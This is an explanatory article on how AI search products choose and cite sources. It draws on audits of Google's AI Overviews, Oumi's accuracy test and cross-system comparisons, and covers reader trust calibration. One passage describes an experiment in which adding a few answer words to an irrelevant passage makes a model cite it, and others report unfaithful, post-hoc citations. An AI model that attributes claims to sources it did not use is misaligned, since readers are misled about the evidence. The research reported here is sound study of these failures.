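# Bias and Trust in AI Search: How Answer Engines Choose Sources and Whether People Rely on Them Wisely

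## How AI search writes an answer, and what bias and trust mean here

In AI search, a language model (a program trained to produce text) takes in web pages for the user and writes one answer from them, usually with links. Conventional search returns a ranked list of links and leaves the user to choose what to read. Well-known examples of AI search are ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on some of Google's results pages. Google says AI Overviews reach more than two billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

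Bias here means that an answer gives some sources, views or claims more weight than they merit. A system that relies too heavily on one encyclopedia is biased in this sense, even if nobody intended it and the answers have no political slant. Misplaced trust means that people believe answers they should doubt, or doubt answers they should believe. The two problems reinforce each other, because people who see only the finished text have little to help them detect bias. The companies publish little more than outlines of how their products work, so most independent knowledge comes from audits, in which researchers send many queries to a system from outside and analyse the responses.

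### From a query to an answer

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's documentation, Google's systems first determine whether to show an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should add something beyond the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to withhold overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, may withhold them on breaking news, and limits them where the web has little good material (a "data void"). Overviews "often don't trigger", according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Users cannot switch them off but can filter for plain web links after searching, as Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains. Xu and colleagues point out that Google does not publish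 the criteria, the thresholds or the list of topics. With ChatGPT, the first decision is whether to search at all. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, leaves that choice to the model by default. An answer written without a search is based on what the model learned in training and comes with no freshly retrieved pages to check.

When an AI search system answers from the web, it usually rewrites the query first. In Google's method, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. For a question about a weedy lawn, Google's examples are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". These searches, which the user never typed, determine what kind of page can turn up. If all three had been about herbicides, even a very good page on digging weeds out by hand would have had little chance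 of appearing. ChatGPT similarly sends rewritten queries to outside search providers, and sometimes sends narrower ones after the first results come back. It may also use information it has stored about the user. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants, which ChatGPT turns into a search for vegan ones. This helps with finding a restaurant, but it also means that two people who ask the same question may get answers built from different pages.

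The next step is retrieval, for which Google uses its ordinary search index (its stored record of the web) and ranking systems. To be eligible, a page must be in the index and able to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a link. Since a recent change, its site must also be included in the AI features through Google's console for site owners. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler. A page that doesn't meet these requirements never reaches the model. This biases answers if the missing pages differ in kind from the rest, for example if careful publishers block crawlers while content farms allow them.

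Retrieval tends to bring in more than the model can use, so systems sort the results again (re-ranking) and cut them down. Companies disclose least about this step. ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", which OpenAI does not list. Perplexity promises citations from "reputable news organizations, academic publications, and established content sources" without explaining how it picks or orders them. OpenAI's developer guide does disclose that a setting controls how much text from the results reaches the model, and that the pages consulted often outnumber the pages cited. So a page can be retrieved but not cited, and the reader can't tell whether it shaped the answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) adds the reverse case, in which a page is cited but contributes nothing of substance. Tannenbaum writes for Aiso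 Boost, a company with a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers, but the distinction does not depend on that company's data.

Source selection covers the steps up to this point and the choice of which pages to cite. Synthesis is the writing itself, in which the model combines the selected pages into one text and gives some more weight than others. One page may supply ten sentences and another half a clause, but their links will look the same. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps and found that they differ between products. A model can also misreport a page it uses, or write something that comes from no page at all. Google played down the last possibility in *AI Overviews*, a 2024 blog post, which said that overviews generally do not make things up and that their errors usually have other causes, such as misinterpreted queries. By 2025, Google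 conceded that AI Mode, its more conversational search product, might misinterpret web content, miss context or, in rare cases, confidently present something inaccurate.

A language model can write a claim first and find a page to cite for it afterwards. According to Google's documentation, its models identify further supporting pages while they are generating a response. The documentation does not specify whether a given link marks the page a sentence came from or one that merely matches it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the source to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of the citations in its test were unfaithful.

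Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to an irrelevant passage can make a model cite it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims moved to the altered passage in this way; on a fourth set, drawn from other web pages, 3% did. Nobody outside the companies knows the rate for commercial products,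 which use far larger models. But the experiment is reason enough not to assume that the links under an answer show which sources the model used to write it.

### What one text hides

On a conventional results page for the weedy lawn, a herbicide manufacturer, a gardening society and a forum thread would each appear under their own name. If the manufacturer recommends spraying and the society advises against it, the user can see that they disagree and can guess why. An AI answer that merges the three into one paragraph may reduce this disagreement to a single recommendation. Huang and colleagues observe that the tone of a synthesised text comes partly from the system, not only from its sources. Readers can also lose sight of how strong the evidence is, because a field trial and one gardener's anecdote can each become a flat statement, especially if the model drops words such as "may" or "perhaps"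 that a source used to signal uncertainty.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a review of AI Overviews and AI Mode with young users in mind, found that both features gave forums and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. A list of links would at least have shown readers what kind of source each one was.

Lists of search results are not neutral either. Google has always chosen what to put at the top, and the ranking doesn't show which results rest on weak evidence. If most of the web leans one way on a topic, the results will too, and Google acknowledges that AI Mode may reflect the same imbalance. It also acknowledges the opposite fault, that a comparison may make two unlike things look equivalent. But a list still shows separately named sources on the same screen, so readers can get a second opinion.

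### Four properties of an answer

People discussing AI search often conflate four properties: whether the answer is correct, whether the cited pages support its claims, whether the sources are credible, and whether the selection of sources is balanced. A claim is supported if at least one cited page backs it, regardless of whether the claim is true. A selection is balanced if it gives each view roughly the weight that the evidence justifies, rather than equal space.

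An invented example shows that each of the four properties can hold without the other three. Suppose a weedkiller harms bees at the dose on its label. Three in four sound studies find this harm, and the rest, which tested a much weaker dose, find none. Someone asks whether the product is safe for bees at the label dose. Each row below shows one property holding while the other three fail.

| The only property that holds | The answer | What it cites |
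|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "No, it harms them." | One anonymous sales page for a rival product, which never mentions bees |
| Supported claim | "Yes, it is safe." | Only the manufacturer's advertisement, which makes exactly this claim |
| Credible source | "Yes, it is safe." | Only a respected university's study of the much weaker dose |
| Balanced selection | "Yes, and it helps them breed." | Four anonymous blog posts, three reporting harm and one reporting none at a weaker dose |

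The university study is the example most likely to fool a careful reader, who sees a reputable name and checks no further. That example is invented, but real AI answers also misreport good sources. In AI Overviews from spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claim.

Research on these products began with support, the property easiest to check from outside. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, recent Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Then 34 human annotators compared the answers with the pages they cited. They counted a sentence as fully supported only if its citations together backed everything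 in it. An average of 51.5% of sentences met this standard, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

One answer in the paper included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited was about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. People who ask about the telescope tend to know little about it, so they would probably not have noticed the mismatch.

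Liu and colleagues also found that the answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They suggest that some systems copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with material that did not fit the question. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the correlation is based on only four products. The 51.5% figure means that readers who followed the links would not have found full support for about half of the sentences, though those sentences may still have been true. The companies have since replaced or closed the versions tested, so the figure is a starting point for this research but does not show how the products perform now.

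### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means how much a person says they believe an answer. Reliance means whether they act on the answer or adopt it as their own. People can report low trust in AI search and still use its answer because it is there and they are in a hurry, so a survey of trust is weak evidence about reliance. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches correctness. Well-calibrated trust is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

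Readers can trust a system less without their trust being better calibrated. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Reader A accepts all of them, including the 10 wrong ones. Reader B has heard that AI makes mistakes and rejects 30 answers at random. On average, 3 of those are wrong and 27 are right, which leaves Reader B with 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Counting only the errors accepted, Reader B overrelies less than Reader A. But one in ten of the answers Reader B accepts is still wrong, and Reader B has also rejected 27 right answers.

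Reader C rejects only 12 answers, but 8 of them are wrong. Of the 88 answers Reader C keeps, 86 are right and 2 are wrong, an error rate of about 2%. Reader C differs from Reader B in being able to tell good answers from bad, and people don't gain that ability from a general warning that AI can err. Similarly, if people in an experiment rate their trust in every answer at 7 out of 10, then at 5 after a warning, their trust has fallen but their calibration has not changed.

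Reader C needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The wording may not help, since Common Sense Media's reviewers found that Google's two features presented both with the same confidence. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people tend to over-rely on AI output that carries no explicit sign of uncertainty. Reader C may therefore have to check the sources. Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place. OpenAI advises opening a cited source to see whether it supports the answer. Perplexity also invites users to verify its answers, but on the same help page it advertises that they remove the need to go through numerous web pages.

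## Google's AI Overviews measured over 40 days in 2026

Xu and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews by running 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They recorded when an overview appeared, which pages it cited, how credible those sites were and whether the pages supported the overview's claims.

The queries came from Google Trends, which lists searches that are popular or gaining popularity. Once a day, a program exported the US lists for 19 topics and typed the queries into Google letter by letter, with irregular pauses, to avoid looking like a bot. Each search ran in a browser with no history or cookies. If an overview appeared, the program clicked "Show more" and saved the full text, its links and every other link on the first results page. It then downloaded the pages the overview cited. All the searches came from Northern Virginia, so the results describe what Google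 shows people in the United States.

People typed these queries themselves, which is an advantage over questions that researchers invent. But trending searches are an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. Just over half were about sport, 15% about entertainment and only 0.5% about health.

Nearly a quarter of the queries trended on more than one date, so the researchers could see how stable the overviews were. Google made the same decision about whether to show an overview 96% of the time from one date to the next. But only 0.06% of successive overviews had identical text, and only 0.24% cited an identical set of pages. On average, two successive overviews shared about 16% of their combined links. New developments in the news must account for some of these changes, but checking the sources of one day's overview still tells a reader little about the sources of the next day's.

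### How the researchers checked the claims

An overview typically contains a dozen separate facts. Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. For example, an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, in which American football teams pick new players, became 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh from 23 to 25 April and that ABC would broadcast it. The model checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

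The model compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reports exactly this. |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages give that time for the 2025 ceremony, and a usual length of three and a half hours. |
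| Ambiguous | Sources that conflict with each other | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. One page dates the film to 2023 and another to 2024. |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | Artemis II, a NASA mission with a crew, orbits the Moon. The pages describe a flight around the Moon that never enters orbit. |
| Omitted | No mention of the claim | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival. The pages name other sellers. |

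Claims labeled "clear" or "vague" count as supported, and the rest count as unsupported. The "vague" label can be generous, as in the Oscars example, where no page gave an end time for the 2026 ceremony. A claim labeled "incorrect" contradicts a cited page, but it may still be true if the page is wrong.

Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked the model's work by hand. In 100 overviews they found fault with only 24 of 1,379 claims, but the model had missed 273 other facts, about one in six. The NFL example has such a gap, since the overview listed ESPN first among the broadcasters but none of the 13 claims records that ESPN itself would show the draft.

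The students then reviewed 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated the overview too favorably. The students agreed with all 60 "unsupported" verdicts, so the model probably did not flag many claims wrongly. The check is weaker evidence about failures the model missed, because it included only 20 of the almost 83,000 "clear" verdicts, and one of those 20 was wrong. If one in 20 of all the "clear" verdicts were wrong, there would be more than 4,000 wrong labels, although some of those claims might still count as "vague".

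### When an overview appears

Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the queries. It showed one for 64.7% of questions, compared with 9.5% of other queries. Among questions, the rate was 84.3% for those beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". Longer queries were also more likely to produce one, even when they were not questions.

The rate ranged by topic from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. It was 7.5% for politics, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects, but 26.6% for health, which is also sensitive. The health rate was almost twice the average. These figures do not separate the effect of topic from that of phrasing. If people look up politicians by name but ask questions about symptoms, part of the gap between politics and health would come from phrasing. Google's stated caution about breaking news is also hard to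 see in the data. The overall rate rose to 32.1% on 2 April, when searches about the launch of Artemis II peaked.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found overviews for a much higher share of queries, 67% in the US in 2025. Its authors sent the same 11,372 English queries to Google from seven countries in 2024 and again in 2025, and from another 236 countries in late 2025. Most of the queries came from collections that researchers use to test search and question-answering systems. Two-thirds were questions, compared with fewer than 8% of the trending queries of 2026. Most of the difference disappears when only questions are compared, since 74% of them produced an overview in the seven countries and 64.7% did in the later US audit. Neither 13.7% nor 67% is therefore a good estimate for all Google searches.

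Aral and colleagues repeated the same queries, so they could show how Google's behaviour had changed. Overviews were available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later, though not in France, Turkey, China or Cuba. The share of Covid queries with an overview rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues write that this change came almost overnight, and connect it to an order against "federal censorship" that President Trump signed in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Their data can't establish the timing or the cause, because they cover 74 Covid queries with one snapshot from late 2024 and others from the second half of 2025. Google could have changed its policy at any point in between, for any number of reasons. The data better support their finding that only half of the overviews on Covid showed any references, compared with 92% of the others.

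### Which sources Google cites

The median overview in the 40-day audit cited eight pages. The sites with the most citations were YouTube (5.5%), Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook (3.7%), Instagram (3.7%) and USA Today (2.8%). More than half of the sites appeared only once.

Of the sites that overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear anywhere on the first results page for the same query, and only 25.0% were among the top five results, although Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results". The sites missing from the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than the other cited sites, and far fewer of them were platforms for unvetted user posts (3.4% against 18.5%). Query fan-out could produce this pattern, because a page that ranks badly for the user's own words may rank well for one of the searches the model adds.

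Xu and colleagues measured credibility with a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, while the links on the first results page averaged 0.611. Overviews scored higher in all 19 topics, though in three the samples were too small to rule out chance.

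This result is good for Google, but it depends on comparing overviews with the entire first page of results. That page had about 32 links on average, and more than two in five led to social media and other platforms for unvetted posts, against 14% of the links in overviews. Few people read that many links, and when the researchers compared overviews with only the top one, two or three, the overviews' sources scored lower. An overview therefore gives better sources than clicking on a result at random, but slightly weaker ones than opening the first result.

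Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, that overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than the first page of traditional results. One difference is that they used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and merged its medium and low tiers into one "low credibility" category. An outlet with patchy sourcing therefore counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. The ratings also covered only 18.7% of the domains in overviews and 20.8% of those in traditional results. The score in the 2026 audit covered 60.4% of the links in overviews and 48.6% of those on the first page.

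Xu and colleagues cite the coarse categories as a reason to revisit the finding. But an appendix to their paper suggests that the measure is not the main cause of the conflict. When they applied Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual accuracy to the links, overviews still scored higher than the full first page (0.696 versus 0.590).

What the overviews are compared with probably matters more. Aral and colleagues used the traditional results that Google lists with a text snippet, whereas the later audit counted every link on the page, including many to social platforms. In two further checks in the same appendix, the researchers kept only sites that also appear on another list of credibility ratings. The gap on their main score then shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01, and the averages for both overviews and first pages rose to about 0.8. The excluded sites must therefore have had low scores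 and created most of the gap. Social platforms are the most likely candidates. The two audits also used different queries in different years, so the choice of comparison may not explain everything.

A third study fits this explanation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the pages cited in its AI Overviews with the top five traditional results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They scored each page on six criteria, such as whether it names a qualified author or reviewer and whether it discloses funding. The overviews' pages scored slightly worse on four criteria, by at most 0.19 standard deviations, and about the same on two. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the traditional results included more pages from academic and government bodies, such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's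 National Health Service. Agnoli and colleagues contrast their result with the 40-day audit's, but their result agrees with what the audit found for the top few links.

The choice of baseline also affects whether overviews seem to favour big sites. Aral and colleagues report that overviews link more often than traditional results to the 1,000 most popular domains and less often to obscure ones. In the 40-day audit, overviews looked more varied than the first page of results. The top 100 sites received 57.1% of the citations in overviews but 72.3% of the links on first pages. First pages had so many links to a few social platforms that almost any selection would look varied by comparison.

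Aral and colleagues also found that overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This result again covers only the fifth of domains that have ratings. A different political mix also does not prove bias, because nobody has established which mix the evidence justifies. Their comparison of the text is more relevant to synthesis. The sentences in an overview were closer to one another in meaning than the snippets on a results page, even after a program had paraphrased both to remove differences in style. An overview could produce this result by playing down disagreement or simply by staying on the subject.

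### How often the cited pages support the claims

In the 40-day audit, the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and failed to support 11.0%. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the sources disagreed with each other. At least one page supports each disputed claim, so counting those claims as supported would lower the failure rate to 9.6%.

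AXS may well sell tickets for Coachella, as the overview claimed, but a reader cannot confirm it from the linked pages. Google's system must have found such a claim somewhere other than the text of those pages, which is relevant to a Munich court's ruling that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. Claims that contradict the linked pages are rarer but worse. Readers have to open the links to discover the conflict, and people click less when an overview appears.

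The audit probably overstates the problem, partly because the program did not read pages on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and similar platforms, so a claim drawn from one of those pages could look unsupported. About 60% of the claims that the other pages contradicted or did not mention came from overviews that linked to these platforms. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the overall failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is too favorable to Google, because when a Facebook post supports a claim that another cited page contradicts, the sources still disagree. If the unread pages supported only the claims that no other page mentioned, the rate would be about 6.7%.

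The second reason is that some cited pages carry live data. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims were supported, because many of the queries asked for a weather forecast. An overview might report the temperature correctly from Google's weather feed, but the program often downloaded the cited page hours or days later, when the figures had changed. Queries about school closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. These changes badly distort the climate figure, but they probably shift the total by less than one percentage point, because only 128 of the 7,583 overviews were in that category.

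Support was highest in health (94.8%), politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter rules where errors can do harm. They also note that support tends to be higher on topics with plenty of authoritative writing, which could produce the same ranking without stricter rules. The health figure is based on only 74 overviews. It also excludes advice and recommendations, which the model was instructed to leave out when extracting claims, although advice is much of what people want from a health answer.

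Agnoli and colleagues did count advice. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake appeared on none of the cited pages. Across their health questions, an estimated 56.7% of the statements with citations had support, compared with 94.8% in the earlier audit's health category. Their questions were also much harder and longer than trending searches, averaging 44 words.

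### Why better sources do not ensure support

In the 40-day audit, the quality of a source made little difference to whether the cited page supported the claim. The credibility score rates a whole site, so a Reuters article can score well even when it is about a different subject and doesn't contain the claim.

The most common failure was a claim that no cited page mentioned. If the model drew that claim from its training, or from a page it did not cite, replacing a cited blog with a medical journal would not prevent the failure. Better sources would not necessarily prevent contradictions either. In the Artemis II example, the cited text explicitly stated that the spacecraft would not enter lunar orbit, but the overview placed it there. To reduce such errors, Google would have to improve how the model reads pages and writes answers, as well as how it selects pages.

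Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy as well as support. They took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, losing points mostly by leaving things out. Doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions made such a claim.

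The share of a health overview's statements that had support was almost unrelated to its score, with a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation. Among shorter questions, there was a weak positive correlation of 0.06. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for the rest. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations: the web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Imperfect grading could also hide a real relation, since programs scored both measures and their errors would pull the correlation towards zero.

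### Oumi's test for The New York Times

The 40-day audit did not measure whether the overviews were true, but the AI start-up Oumi did, at the request of The New York Times. Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the overviews. The Times published the results in April 2026, and The Star ran the same article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

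The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and had GPT-5 compare it with the known answer. A second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited sources supported every claim. Oumi sells tools for building models of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they find problems.

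Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. With Gemini 3, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question, so an overview that gave the right year but added a false detail would still count as correct.

One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't give an opening date, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another overview reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, yet it linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its members.

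Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google had documented both faults the year before. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000. The researchers found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of all the questions asked for a date. When they compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions, they dropped 145 because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed with the answer key. That is 12%, but the figure is probably lower for the full test, because the researchers had kept questions that three leading models got wrong, and such questions are more likely to have a wrong answer key.

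Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. But similar scores don't prove that the original answer key was sound. Haas and colleagues removed faulty questions, which tends to raise scores, but they also removed easy ones to keep the test hard, which tends to lower them.

Still, a faulty answer key cannot explain everything Oumi found. It would probably make overviews look less accurate than they are, because some right answers would be marked wrong. This would happen in both rounds, so the rise from 85% to 91% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone. The key also has little effect on the 56% figure, because checking whether a page supports a claim requires the key only to decide which answers count as correct.

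Google's other objection, that SimpleQA's questions are unlike ordinary searches, is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA to be difficult. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that leading models of the time, without search, answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Google's own test of Gemini 3 without search found errors 28% of the time, and Google says overviews are more accurate because they search first. A 9% error rate on obscure dates and names does not estimate the error rate on ordinary searches, many of which are easier but some of which have no single right answer.

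The same problem affects the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This figure comes from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's searches, more than five trillion a year, but many searches produce no overview. If 13.7% of searches produce one, as in the 40-day audit, the same calculation gives about seven million wrong answers an hour. Even that assumes that people ask questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

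### Why one rate is 11% and the other 56%

The 11% in the 40-day audit is a share of claims, while Oumi's 56% is a share of answers. If an overview makes 13 claims and its sources support 12, the answer is not fully supported. When each answer contains many claims, even a low failure rate for claims leaves few fully supported answers.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so about 58% had at least one unsupported claim, very close to Oumi's 56%. With about 13 claims per overview, only about 22% of overviews would have had no unsupported claims if those claims had been spread at random. The real share was higher because the unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

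| Study | Queries | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending US searches | 11.0% | 58.1% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions from SimpleQA | 33% | 56% of correct answers |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions from HealthBench | About 43% of statements with citations | No figure |

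The figures for answers are similar, but Oumi's failure rate for claims is three times as high. For both results to hold, its overviews must have been shorter, or the failed claims must have been more concentrated in particular overviews. The choice of queries may help explain the higher rate. News sites cover a football draft in detail, whereas few pages may mention the founding of a small Colombian town.

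The studies also gave their checking models different text. Xu and colleagues supplied the full text of every cited page that they could read. Oumi used only the passages that Google's links highlight, plus the page titles and addresses. Oumi's approach is closer to what a hurried reader sees after clicking, but a claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail Oumi's check and pass Xu and colleagues'. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages that Google had attached to it. They left out statements without a citation, including factual claims that made up a fifth of all the statements in their overviews.

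Finally, the models apply different standards of support. In the 40-day audit, "vague" support counted, as in the Oscars example. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Oumi's model and compared it with human readers on 100 statements. The model rated 54% of them as supported, and the readers rated 67%. The estimate of 56.7% for their full set already corrects for this difference, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 45% to 69%. Oumi reported a much lower error rate for its newer model, about 3%, based on a hand check of 25 accurate overviews.

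## The same questions put to several systems: who is cited and how much each source counts

The audits of Google's AI Overviews do not show whether other products would have picked the same pages. Huang and colleagues tested this by sending the same 11,000 queries to several systems. They found that people who type the same words into different products get answers from different sources, with no on-screen notice of the difference. They call this "answer bubbles."

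The queries came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches from around 2018. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 for each of 11 topics, including music, religion and technology. They sent every query to Google and saved the conventional results and any AI Overview. They also sent every query to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both with web search ("GPT search") and without it. As a further check, they used Perplexity's search service and had Grok 4.1 Fast write the answers.

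The researchers tested the OpenAI and Perplexity systems through developer interfaces, which differ somewhat from the products people use. GPT search cited a median of three sources, while ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a later comparison of four AI search products. The earlier results show how much systems can differ on the same question, but they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT cites today.

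### Which sites each system cites

Huang and colleagues listed the 100 domains (site addresses such as wikipedia.org) that each system cited most, then compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. The two Google systems overlapped by 68%. GPT search overlapped by only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with conventional Google.

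These percentages make the lists look more different than they are. If two lists of 100 domains share 40, they contain 160 different domains between them, and 40 divided by 160 is 25%. So GPT search shared about 40 of its top 100 domains with conventional Google, Perplexity about 55, and AI Overviews about 81.

The systems also favoured different kinds of site.

| Share of cited domains | GPT search | AI Overviews | Perplexity | Conventional Google |
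|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Video | 6.9% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |

Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system. Conventional Google listed it for 81% of queries, Perplexity for 58%, GPT search for 49% and AI Overviews for 28%. Google showed an overview for only 57.8% of queries, so if the 28% is a share of all queries, about half of the overviews cited Wikipedia. Wikipedia was one of nine or ten links in conventional Google and typically one of three in GPT search.

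The systems differ most in their use of social media and forums. Conventional Google listed Reddit for 42% of queries, whereas GPT search cited almost no social sites. Leaving these sites out doesn't hurt someone looking up the date of a battle, but someone who wants to know which lawnmower breaks down after two summers may find owners' complaints more useful than an encyclopedia.

### Overlap on other queries

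Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared the individual pages that each system returned or cited for the same query, which lists of most-cited domains do not show. In December 2025 they put 11,500 queries to conventional Google, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google's chatbot model, with search switched on). The set included ordinary searches, shopping queries, debate questions and requests for services "near me".

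For the average query, AI Overviews and the conventional results shared 18% of their combined pages. Gemini shared 16% with the conventional results and only 11% with AI Overviews, although Google runs all three. Each returned about nine sources, so list length does not explain the low overlap. The 18% is compatible with the 68% that Huang and colleagues found, because two systems can draw on the same large sites and still choose different pages. Overlap between AI Overviews and the conventional results was highest for debate questions (24%) and lowest for product searches typed as keywords (8%).

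*Navigating the Shift*, a University of Toronto study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also found little overlap for shopping queries. The researchers wrote 1,000 queries asking for rankings of consumer products, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", and compared the domains in Google's top ten results with those that four AI systems cited. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited none of the domains in Google's top ten.

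A separate set of 300 queries about consumer electronics suggests why. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's links, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. The AI systems relied on independent media and manufacturers' own sites. When the query suggested that the user was ready to buy, 52% to 68% of the AI systems' citations were to manufacturers and other company sites. A shopper might reasonably want the manufacturer's page at that point, but might not realise how much of the answer came from companies with something to sell.

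The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. For queries about cars, the median age of cited pages was 148 days for Claude, 162 for GPT-4o and 217 for Perplexity, compared with 493 for Google. But Chen and colleagues could date fewer than half of the car pages from Google and Perplexity, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Whether the unfamiliar sites are worse

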